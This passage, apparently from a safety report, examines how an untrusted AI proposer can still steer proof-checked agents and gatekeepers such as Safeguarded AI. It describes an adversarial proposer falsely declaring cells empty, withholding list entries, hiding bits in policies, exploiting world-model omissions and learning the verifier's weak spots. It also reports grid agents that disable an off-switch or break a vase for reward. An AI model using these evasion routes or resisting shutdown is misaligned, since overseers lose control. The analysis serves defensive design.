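The last step prevents actions in nearly empty cells from having an advantage. Suppose one cell has a single accepted action and another has nine. If the designers chose a cell at random and then one of its actions at random, the lone action would come up half the time and each of the others one time in 18. If they instead give each cell ten numbered slots and leave the unused ones blank, every action has a chance of 1/2 × 1/10, or one in 20. Half of all attempts land on a blank, but the rest are equally likely to select any of the ten actions.

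The general proof uses the same calculation. An action is selected only if the designers choose its cell and then its number, and the probability of each choice is the same for every action. Bellare and colleagues show that an attempt fails at most 80% of the time, so 100 attempts almost never all fail.

Suppose actions are 64 bits long and 2⁵⁰ of them (about a quadrillion) pass. The method would typically settle on 2³⁸ cells with about 4,096 accepted actions each. The solver never has to list more than 8,192 actions, even though the draw covers all 2⁵⁰.

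Designers adapting the method to proofs should hash only the action, not the action together with its proof. Otherwise, an action with 1,000 valid proofs would be 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as an action with one. To sample from a base distribution instead of uniformly, they can give each action a number of labels proportional to its base probability and hash the labels.

In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong, *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposed a simpler scheme for solvers that may be hostile. The designers hash all possible outputs into m cells, pick one at random, and accept any satisfactory answer that falls in it. The solver still chooses within the cell, but if dangerous answers are much rarer than satisfactory ones, a random cell will probably contain many satisfactory answers and no dangerous ones. Let S be the number of satisfactory answers and D the number of those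 that are dangerous. The post proves that

P(the cell contains a dangerous answer) ≤ D / m

and that the chance of finding no satisfactory answer in the cell is at most about m / S. The designers therefore want m to be much larger than D and much smaller than S.

In the 64-bit example, suppose 2²⁰ (about a million) of the accepted actions are harmful, or one in a billion. The table gives the chance of a harmful action if the proposer is an adversary.

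| Method | Chance of a harmful action |
|---|---|
| The proposer chooses from the whole accepted set | 100% |
| The proposer chooses from one random cell | about 1 in 262,000 |
| The designers draw from a complete list of the cell | about 1 in a billion |
| The proposer may call cells empty without proof, and the designers keep trying new ones | up to 100% |

### When the solver reports that nothing passes

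If the proposer claims that a cell is empty, the designers will naturally try another. An adversary can make this claim about every cell until one with a harmful action comes up, so the proposer decides which cell is used even though each is drawn at random. In the example, this takes about 262,000 tries on average, or three days at one try per second. The LessWrong post also warns that designers who get no answer may reduce the number of cells to make the task easier, until the proposer can give a dangerous answer.

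A partial list has a similar effect. The numbered slots limit how much the proposer can gain from a single attempt, because omitting harmless actions leaves their slots blank without making the harmful ones more likely. But if the proposer lists only harmful actions and the designers try again after each blank until they select an action, that action is certain to be harmful.

The proposer's most damaging lie is that no cell is too full. If the designers believe it when all quadrillion accepted actions are in one cell, the proposer can list 8,192 harmful ones and leave out the rest, and the checker will accept every action on the list.

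Bellare and colleagues avoid all of this by assuming a truthful solver. With an untrusted proposer, the designers need a proof for each negative answer. A positive answer is easy to support because the proposer only has to show the actions and their proofs, but a claim that no other action passes covers every action the proposer didn't show. In the example, each of the 2³⁸ cells contains about 67 million possible actions, so to certify that a list of 4,096 is complete, the proposer has to rule out all the others.

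A single argument may rule out many actions at once, for example by proving that every plan with the heaters on scores below the fallback. But some actions may satisfy the criterion even though no one can prove that they do. The proposer can't list such an action without a proof, and can't refute it because it does satisfy the criterion. One such action among 67 million is enough to prevent that kind of certificate. The designers could instead count an action as accepted only if it has a proof of at most a million steps, but to exclude an action, the proposer would then have to show that no proof that short exists. Most complexity theorists expect that some claims of this kind have no short proofs.

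Designers can avoid these proofs if they accept a weaker result. They can fix the number of cells in advance, allow at most R attempts, and then use the fallback. In the example, even a proposer that lists only harmful actions has about a one in two billion chance of getting one through on each attempt, or about one in 20 million over 100 attempts. That is roughly 50 times as high as with a fair draw but far lower than with no limit. But to fix the number of cells, designers have to know roughly how many actions pass. The LessWrong post suggests studying similar problems with known solutions, but says the choice isn't clear in practice. It also suggests comparing the answers of several solvers, which wouldn't help if they all withheld the same answers.

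For some problems, this kind of sampling is already practical. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts the method of Bellare and colleagues to logical formulas, giving up exact uniformity for speed. In its experiments, the new program ran faster and sampled more evenly than the best existing one that could handle problems of similar size. Solvers for such formulas can also produce certificates that no solution exists, like those Philipp's checkers verify. Criteria about greenhouses and power grids involve probabilities and continuous quantities, so their certificates will likely be much harder to produce.

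### Checking the randomness

Someone also has to supply the random numbers. If the proposer supplies them, it can choose the cell, and if the designers generate them in secret, nobody else can verify the draw.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British government research programme, describes a way to check randomness after the fact. The programme aims to have AI systems supply proofs that a machine is safe, but Dalrymple says it is uncertain whether this is feasible. Instead of a proof, the certificate could be the full record of a randomized calculation whose method is known to give approximately correct answers. The checker confirms that each step is valid and that the random numbers match those from a public beacon, which publishes numbers nobody could have predicted.

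Dalrymple intends these certificates for probability estimates, such as the chance that a controller leaves its safe range. The same check could also be applied to an agent's choice of action. The designers would publish the criterion, the base distribution and the sampling program, and specify which future beacon value to use. Once that value appeared, anyone could rerun the draw and confirm that the agent took the selected action.

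The rules must leave the proposer no choice about which beacon value to use. If it can pick from 1,000 values, it can make a rare action up to 1,000 times as likely, and every certificate will still be valid. When safety is estimated with a randomized test, the proposer must also commit to one action before the beacon value appears. Suppose an unsafe action passes the test 1% of the time. A proposer that commits first has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe action through, but one that sees the value first can search 1,000 unsafe actions and will find about ten that pass.

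A valid record also doesn't show that a list of accepted actions is complete. The beacon can determine which cell the designers search, but a proposer can still claim that the cell is empty. To handle that claim, the designers need either a proof or a limit on the number of attempts.

### Choosing a base distribution

A fair draw is only as safe as the distribution it comes from. The simplest choice is to make every description of an action equally likely, as hashing does without further adjustment, but the number of descriptions has nothing to do with safety. Suppose the greenhouse has 2⁴⁰ acceptable vent settings, and a plan that diverts the village's water specifies both a vent setting and one of 1,024 valve schedules. There are then 1,024 times as many diversion plans as ordinary ones, and a uniform draw selects a diversion plan 99.9% of the time.

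If actions are programs and unused space at the end can contain anything, shorter programs have more descriptions, so uniform sampling picks them more often. A program that is ten bits shorter comes up 1,024 times as often. In Yudkowsky's example, the same bias toward short code might select flooding the workplace.

The LessWrong post assumes that dangerous answers are rare because they must be highly optimized for some harmful purpose. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that computer systems are normally insecure without any optimization. In the commenter's example, a plan to cure cancer is made without hostile intent but leaves a database with its default password, which lets outsiders steal the AI. Nearly every plan might have some flaw of this kind, in which case a randomly chosen plan would probably have one too. The post's defense was that removing a superhuman adversary is still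 worthwhile because people can guard against ordinary carelessness more easily. The post also conceded that the method suits only goals that most satisfactory answers achieve without dangerous side effects.

In the same discussion, the commenter imagined an AI that uses a single bit of influence to pick a database with poor security over a safer one. Another participant answered that a solver left with two random answers can only choose between them and can't set whichever bit it likes. That is correct for random sampling, but it doesn't answer the commenter's main point, because both random answers may use the insecure database.

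Human behavior seems a better base distribution, since people have some record of avoiding disasters. But the checker may accept almost no human plans, because designers want these agents for problems that people haven't solved. If one human plan in a billion passes and one in a million would be catastrophic, the bound on the risk is 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A base distribution is useful only if its plans pass much more often than they cause disasters.

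Designers also have to know the base risk. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent trials without a catastrophe. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) offers an alternative for language-model agents, whose probabilities can be read directly. Its method searches the tree of possible interactions and adds up the probability of the safe ones. But the total covers only interactions within the search's budget, and it depends on a judge to decide which are safe. The method could more easily show that a base distribution is too dangerous than establish that its risk is as low as one in a million.

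In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant called quantilizers a "cool" idea but said that how to train one was an open problem.

### Imitating people in unfamiliar situations

In practice, a base distribution of human behavior would be a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a model can be an unreliable safeguard in situations its training data didn't cover.

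They measure how far a policy is from its base by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes its own actions than the base does. Sampling conditional on acceptance has a divergence of exactly log(1/p), so their results are directly relevant to proof-checked agents. When p is 0.001, the divergence is about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Training penalizes an imitator for giving a low probability to something people did, but penalizes it much less for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose an imitator learns from gardeners who would never take the village's water, but has seen too few heat waves to be sure of this and gives the diversion a probability of 0.1%. If the diversion passes the check and everything else the imitator might do fails, the agent will always divert the water.

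Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behavior and favors those with short programs. Take any such hypothesis, and change it to say that people will act normally until some event E, and then pursue the agent's formal utility almost as well as possible. If E has never happened, both versions fit the data equally well. The changed version is longer by at most

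Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits. Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the utility function, vξ is a number that tells the program how good a policy to look for, and d is a small constant. The imitator has to give the changed version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. So once E happens, a policy that pursues the formal utility almost perfectly has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator. If Δ is 30, the imitator gives this policy a weight of about one in a billion, even if no human would ever act that way. A proof-checked agent that accepts only a billionth of the imitator's behavior might then accept nothing else.

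More data hardly helps, because the bound depends on the data only through E, which must be an event that has not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest such event becomes more complex extremely slowly as data accumulates. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

In the experiment, the language model Mixtral was both the base policy and the student in a conversation. A second policy played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over the conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, so the student also said nothing, which the scoring program rated as neutral. With 10, it used nearly all of its allowed divergence to move toward silence and partly succeeded. Another language model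 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7%.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to accepting about one action in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so this behavior is probably more common in the imitator than in people.

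The experiment supports only part of the theory. The models were too weak to test the theorem, and the silent policy was simple for a reason other than its high reward, which is the reason the theory gives. The teacher could also use its whole budget on one behavior, whereas sampling conditional on acceptance raises the probability of every accepted action by the same factor. Random choice is therefore safer than this experiment suggests if many ordinary actions are accepted, but not if only a few strange ones are.

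Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vents alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open all the roof vents | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
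| Divert the village's water | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person | – | – | 0.15 |

The imitator's action probabilities add up to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 is the probability that it asks a person what to do. If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, it is never more likely to take an action than the people it imitates are. An action that nobody would take then has a probability of zero, and selection cannot raise it.

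This removes the flaw in ordinary imitation, and the requests for help become rare over time. But the imitator can't be computed exactly in practice, and Cohen and colleagues know of no good approximation. They mention replacing the full set of hypotheses with a group of different models, but are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters. They also acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behavior limits how far it can surpass people. If the only actions that pass are ones no person would think of, a cautious imitator gives them little or no probability, and the agent has to ask for help or use its fallback.

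## Narrowing what can pass

Random choice changes only how the agent picks from the accepted set. Designers can also shrink the set by requiring the proposer to prove more. A stricter criterion can exclude unwanted actions, or leave so few actions that the choice among them hardly matters. But each added condition needs its own proof and may also exclude actions the designers would have liked.

### A single correct answer

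If only one action can pass, the proposer has nothing to choose among. Designers could put all possible actions in a fixed order and accept only the first one that meets the original criterion. The proposer would then have to prove that its action meets the criterion and that no earlier action does.

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study criteria of this kind. A problem x may have many valid solutions, but only one of them, s(x), counts as canonical. In the version closest to a proof-checked agent, the prover sends a single message M, and the verifier V has to satisfy

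V(x, M) = s(x) or V(x, M) = reject, for every M

Some message must also lead V to output s(x). A hostile prover can therefore prevent an answer, but it can't substitute a different valid one.

The canonical answer may still be a bad one. Suppose the greenhouse criterion requires a score of 0.75, and only two actions reach it, "Divert the village's whole water supply" and "Open all the roof vents". If the designers list the actions alphabetically, the diversion comes first, so it is the only action that can pass. Even a proposer that shared the designers' goals couldn't open the vents. Ordering the actions by how much water they use would fix this, but the designers would have to realize that water use matters before they could choose that ordering.

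Proving that no earlier action passes can also take a lot of computation. In the earlier example of 64-bit actions, 2⁵⁰ pass, or one in 16,384, so if the order has nothing to do with quality, about 16,000 failing actions come before the first success. If only a million actions pass, about 18 trillion come before it. As with the lists of accepted actions in a cell, a single action whose status nobody can prove is enough to block the certificate.

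Narrowing what can pass also faces a theoretical obstacle. A satisfying assignment for a logical formula is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes the formula true. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, nobody knows how to check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length) that an assignment is the first one in dictionary order. Other rules for picking one assignment don't seem to help. If any rule allowed short, quickly checkable proofs that an assignment is the chosen one for every formula, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to a few levels, which most complexity theorists doubt. Goldwasser and colleagues extend this result to proofs in which the verifier can ask questions over a fixed number of rounds.

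For some problems, it is easier to prove that a solution is the canonical one. Two networks are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other, and there may be many such relabelings. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol with a fixed number of rounds that proves which relabeling comes first. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) covers several problems solvable in polynomial time, including linear programming. For these, checking that a solution is canonical takes much less time than finding one with the best known methods.

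Even then, the proposer can influence the outcome by withholding an answer or choosing when to give one. The first passing action at noon may differ from the one at four o'clock, so the designers have to fix the time of the answer as well as the order.

### Comparing several runs

Designers may be willing to let the proposer choose the vent settings as long as the settings don't reveal secrets. Suppose the agent can read the owner's alarm code and a stranger can see the vents. No single setting proves that the agent is leaking the code, so detecting a leak requires comparing the settings the agent would choose under different codes.

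Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, provide the theory for such comparisons. A trace is the record of one run of a system, state by state. An ordinary property, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file", is one that each trace satisfies or violates on its own. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. One example is observational determinism:

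for all traces t and t′: if t[0] =ʟ t′[0], then t ≈ʟ t′

Here t[0] is the first state of a trace, and the subscript L means "as far as an outsider can tell". If two traces look the same to the outsider at the start, they must look the same throughout, whatever the hidden information is.

Clarkson and Schneider also describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that requires only that. But a programmer could implement the system by always outputting the secret, which the system permits. A proposer has the same kind of freedom when a criterion permits a trillion vent settings, because it chooses which one to output.

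To still hold after this kind of choice, a hyperproperty must be subset-closed, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies it, every subset does too. Observational determinism is subset-closed, but generalized noninterference, another well-known security condition, is not. It requires that for any two runs there be a third with the hidden inputs of one and the visible events of the other, and removing runs can remove that third one.

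A checker that examines one action at a time can't test any of this. The proposer would have to submit a policy, a program that turns observations into vent settings, and a proof about it. The standard technique is self-composition, which joins two copies of the program into one. The proof has to show that if both copies start with the same public inputs, they end with the same public outputs, whatever their hidden inputs. Clarkson and Schneider extend this to conditions that k runs can refute, using k copies. Two copies of a model with a million states have a trillion pairs of states, although a good proof doesn't require checking them one by one. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* reports that tools for checking the designs of industrial systems can now verify a larger class of hyperproperties in this way.

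This condition limits how much the proposer can communicate, but the proposer can still encode a message in the policy when it writes the program. If the policy depends only on a thermometer with 50 possible readings, and each reading leads to one of 2⁴⁰ settings, the choice of policy can carry up to 2,000 bits, far less than the 4.2 million bits a year that a free choice every five minutes allowed. The version of observational determinism above also permits leaks through whether a program finishes, so a policy could still leak information by failing to produce an action.

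The condition also excludes some useful behavior. If soil readings are confidential, the vents can't visibly respond to dry soil. Nor does the condition protect the village. A policy that diverts the water whenever the thermometer reads 34 °C satisfies it, because the policy behaves the same whatever the alarm code is.

### Limits on side effects

An impact measure can exclude actions like the diversion without listing them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose subtracting a penalty from an AI's utility based on how much switching the AI on is likely to change the world. One version tracks billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of their values. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could take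 over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of changes in the world. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals that need not resemble what the designers want. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

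R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i from then on if it tried. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

A proof-checked agent could require this adjusted score to be at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the greenhouse has two auxiliary goals, filling the water tank and drying the soil, and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

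| Action | Fill the tank | Dry the soil | Relative change | Formal score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vents as they are (fallback) | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Open one vent | 12 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Open all the roof vents | 12 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Divert the village's water | 2 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

For the diversion, the abilities change by 10 and 4, a total of 14 out of 20, so the adjusted score is 0.90 − 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.43. The checker now rejects it, even though neither goal mentions the village. To show this kind of result for a real system, the proposer must bound the best possible performance at each auxiliary goal from above and below, which is usually much harder than calculating the effect of one action.

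In this table, the roof vents pass and the diversion fails for any λ between about 0.57 and 3. Other auxiliary goals may leave no such range. If the only auxiliary goal were keeping pests out, open vents would incur a penalty and diverting the water would not, so raising λ would eliminate the vents but never the diversion. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn that designers who start with a very heavy penalty and gradually reduce it may see the AI do nothing for a million steps, then go straight to dangerous behavior on the next.

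The experiments were more encouraging. Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small simulated grids with hazards such as a crate that could get stuck in a corner and a person in the way. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of them. The full version of attainable utility preservation avoided it in all five, even though the auxiliary goals were random. Five random goals were enough in the grid with the crate, which suggests that abilities in such a grid tend to rise and fall together. The result is weaker evidence about a village, and if the world model omits the village, no auxiliary goal can depend on it.

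Small changes in how the penalty was defined made a large difference. When the penalty compared the agent's situation with what would have happened had it never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In another grid, the agent could disable its off-switch. Under a simple version of the penalty, the value for doing this was 1 instead of 250, because the calculation was based on the assumption that an agent that did nothing now could still disable the switch a moment later. Simulating several steps ahead solved the problem in that grid.

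A proposer could also divide a large change into small ones. If designers cap the penalty for each action, the proposer can drain the reservoir 1% at a time. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the possibility that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest a patch for this, but caution that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. Naiff and Goel still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive" in *Low-impact agency* (2023).

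*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a more recent method that adjusts λ during use and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee would suit a greenhouse, where the designers can tolerate some failures, but it would help little if the first failure were catastrophic or if nobody recognized an outcome as undesirable.

### Proofs over many world models

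The penalty is only as accurate as the world model used to calculate it. Designers who aren't sure of their model can require a proof that the action is safe in every model they consider plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose these models so that the true one is probably among them.

They start with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and update the probabilities as data arrives. They then rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything above it. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior probability, and δ the chance of error that the designers will tolerate. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

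P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ max P(harm | a, τ), taken over all the theories τ that are kept

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability never rises on average as data arrives. This means there is at most a δ chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δP(τ*). If it never falls that low, it stays above α, so the theory remains on the list and the maximum includes it.

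The bound holds for all actions and all times at once. This is valuable against an untrusted proposer, which could search for an action that exploits an error in a particular model. If the true theory is on the list, the proposer cannot find an action that passes and has more than the permitted chance of harm, however long it searches.

Suppose harm means that the village runs out of water or most of the seedlings die, the designers accept a 5% chance of harm, and α is 0.1.

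| Theory | Probability | Kept? | Harm if the roof vents open | Harm if the water is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The village has its own well | 0.60 | yes | 1% | 2% |
| The village has a reserve tank | 0.25 | yes | 1% | 5% |
| The village has no other water | 0.10 | yes | 1% | 95% |
| No other water, and a deadly mold outside | 0.05 | no | 80% | 95% |

The roof vents pass because their highest chance of harm among the kept theories is 1%. The diversion fails because of the third theory, even though the two most probable theories would allow it. If the designers lower α to 0.04, the mold theory is kept and the roof vents fail too.

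The guarantee often requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million. The list might then include a great many strange theories, any one of which can block an action. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Rewards depended on ten hidden bits, which gave 1,024 theories, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each safety rule. With α near 1, the rule rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. All 1,024 theories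 started out equally likely, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.00005, which is presumably low enough to reject almost every action.

Even a rule that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when each action could carry up to a 10% chance of causing one. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%. The error probability δ covers the whole game, but the risk limit applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates over the turns.

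Theories can also differ about what counts as harm, so this method can narrow the specification gap as well as protect against false axioms. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts harm and another that predicts recorded harm. No data can distinguish the two while the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories, so an agent can avoid even the first act of tampering with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the probabilities efficiently, how to limit excessive caution, and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of the risk.

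### Which problem each remedy solves

None of the four remedies both closes the specification gap and removes the proposer's choice among passing actions.

| Remedy | Specification gap | Choice among passing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer | Open: the canonical action may be the diversion | Closed, apart from silence and timing |
| Comparing runs | Open: a policy can divert the water every time | Partly closed: settings can't depend on hidden information |
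| Limits on side effects | Partly closed: excludes harm that also changes an auxiliary ability | Open among low-impact actions |
| Many world models | Partly closed: covers errors that some plausible theory corrects | Open among actions that every theory allows |

Designers could combine two of these and accept only the first action, in a fixed order, that counts as safe under every kept theory. Ruling out an earlier action would then take only a proof that it fails under one of those theories. But fewer actions would pass this stricter test, so there would be more earlier actions to rule out.

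### Forbidding one thing at a time

The simplest way to narrow a criterion is to wait for a bad proposal and forbid it. Yudkowsky objects, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, that the next proposal may be the most similar action that the new rule doesn't cover. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As it becomes more capable, it plans to administer heroin. The programmers forbid that, but each new rule works only until the AI discovers more options. It turns to cocaine. When they forbid all forced drugging by the AI, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily.

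Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern: something is searching for ways to reach the same goal, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar actions, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, people can check every square, so a ban on the center leaves no hidden substitute. In a proof-checked agent, the first condition depends on the proposer. If the proposer samples at random, it doesn't look for the nearest substitute, so each prohibition permanently removes some of the risk, but a proposer that optimizes a fixed measure will probably find that substitute.

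A commenter, Paul, agreed with the reasoning but doubted that sensible people would build an AI to maximize an explicit goal with ad hoc exceptions, because that design looks doomed from the start. The author replied that advanced systems would probably maximize something over a rich set of options at some point. Paul's objection is harder to apply to a proof-checked agent, because an explicit criterion and a free search define it.

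Prohibitions can work well if they fail independently. Suppose a million of the accepted actions are harmful, and each rule removes half of the remaining harmful actions and a tenth of the remaining wanted ones. After 20 rules, about one harmful action and 12% of the wanted ones remain. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that the rules fail independently, since the harmful actions that survive one rule may resemble each other in ways that the next rule also misses.

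Designers who respond with broader rules lose wanted actions faster. Suppose six actions in the greenhouse are acceptable and better than the fallback: taking a few buckets from the village's supply, buying a tanker of water, misting lightly from the greenhouse's own tank, opening one vent, opening all the roof vents, and unrolling a shade cloth. Motors operate the vents and the cloth.

| Bad proposal | New rule | Wanted actions also lost | Wanted actions left |
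|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the village's whole supply | No water from the village's supply | A few buckets | 5 |
| Pump out the village's fire pond | No water from outside the greenhouse | Tanker | 4 |
| Empty the greenhouse's tank just before a heat wave | No misting | Light misting | 3 |
| Run the fans so hard that the village loses power | No motors | One vent, roof vents, shade cloth | 0 |

After four rules, only the fallback passes, and half the seedlings die. Each rule was a reasonable response to a real danger, but it also blocked actions other than the dangerous one.

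More precise rules would exclude fewer good plans. A limit of 100 liters from the village's supply would have stopped the diversion but still allowed the buckets, and a limit on electric power would still have allowed the vents. But to set such limits, the designers need to know how much the village can spare of every resource that a proposer might use. Arbital recommends the opposite approach, in which an AI may use only kinds of plans that people have approved. This prevents the search for substitutes outside the approved kinds, but it also excludes any good plan of a kind that nobody has thought to approve.

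## Proposer choice in guaranteed safe AI and Safeguarded AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described guaranteed safe AI, a general framework for applying formal guarantees to large systems. In a second document that year, Dalrymple planned a British research programme, Safeguarded AI, around one version of the framework, in which a "gatekeeper" stands between a powerful AI system and the power grid or supply chain it controls. Both designs leave the AI system many choices, and supporters have suggested several ways to make those choices harmless.

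### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system combines an AI with a world model, a safety specification (another name for the formal criterion) and a verifier. The verifier measures how well the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. A proof checker is one kind of verifier.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee for a whole policy as well as for single outputs. A system qualifies if

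V(π, m) ∈ P

Here π is the policy, m is the world model, V is the verifier's result, a number between 0 and 1, and P is the set of results the designers permit. For a power grid, V might be a lower bound on the probability that all voltages stay within limits for an hour, and P might be the range from 0.9999 to 1.

The world model can give a set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single one, so designers don't have to specify what they can't predict. For example, they don't have to know how quickly a human operator will answer an alarm if they can prove that the policy is safe for every response time from one to thirty minutes.

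The framework ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Specifications have a separate scale, where level 3 consists of handwritten rules for a few properties and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. A level 10 verifier combined with a level 3 specification still leaves a specification gap.

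The framework doesn't restrict how the AI is produced or require anyone to understand it. Every policy whose result falls in P qualifies, and the training or search process selects one from this accepted set.

### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper in Dalrymple's thesis uses three adapted versions of a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time). The first helps experts write the world model and the specification. The second searches for proofs, which a small, formally verified program then checks. The third becomes the controller, a neural network trained to be easy to verify.

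Teams of people audit the world model because every certificate relies on it. Dalrymple therefore wants a modeling language that both humans and proof tools can read. He doesn't expect people to write the models unaided, since the world is too complicated for that.

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This differs from comparing average injury rates. Suppose a villager would get hurt on 40 of 1,000 equally likely days if the agent did nothing, and an action would prevent all 40 injuries but cause one on each of 10 other days. The average would fall from 4% to 1%, so the action would pass a test like Soares's. Dalrymple's test divides the 10 new injuries by the 960 days that would otherwise have been safe, which gives about 1%, so the action would fail if the limit were 0.5%.

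This protects people from an agent that harms some of them to help others. But an agent that does nothing always scores zero, even when it could easily have prevented all 40 injuries. The specification therefore needs a separate performance requirement. Without one, a proposer can satisfy the specification by withholding help.

If verification of the main controller fails, a backup policy takes over. It performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Soares's design required every action to do at least as well as the fallback. Here the harm test compares actions with doing nothing, so an action can pass even if the backup policy would have done better.

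Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, describes a different test in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main controller has to keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover, and the verifier needs to check only a couple of steps ahead. This makes long-term safety much easier to prove, but the controller can still choose among all the recoverable states.

Suppose the greenhouse and the village share a tank that holds 100 units of water. According to the model, the backup can supply the village as long as 20 units remain, so the gatekeeper accepts any action that leaves at least 20. The backup actually needs 22. A controller that left a random amount between 20 and 100 would leave too little 2.5% of the time, but one that used as much water as the rule allowed would leave too little every time.

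### What the frontier model still chooses

In the general framework, the AI chooses everything about its behavior that the specification leaves open. Frontier models have more influence in the gatekeeper approach because they also help write the criterion.

| Task | What limits the model | What it can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the world model | Human auditors | Which variables and causes to include or leave out |
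| Drafting the specification | Review by experts and affected groups | Which rules and problem cases people get to see |
| Searching for proofs | The proof checker | Which true bound to prove, and whether to supply a proof at all |
| Controlling the system | The specification and the backup policy | Any behavior that has a valid proof |

The first row is the most worrying because an omission there can allow a harmful action to be proved safe. If a model leaves the village out when drafting the greenhouse's world model, a later version of the same model can divert the village's water with a valid proof. The two versions don't need to coordinate, since an honest oversight has the same effect.

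Auditors will find many omissions, but they have to find every important one. If a draft has 50 important omissions and the auditors have an independent 95% chance of catching each one, there is a 92% chance that they miss at least one. This is one reason Ammann opposes fully automating the modeling. She wants narrow AI systems to assist human experts and the finished models to remain open to human audit.

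The training methods that Dalrymple lists could also affect the proposer. One turns the verifier's counterexamples into training data for the controller. Another uses the verifier during training to exclude any action it would reject. Both should produce controllers that pass verification more often, but they also train the proposer on the verifier's verdicts, so it may learn where the criterion is weak.

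### Messages hidden in a safe design

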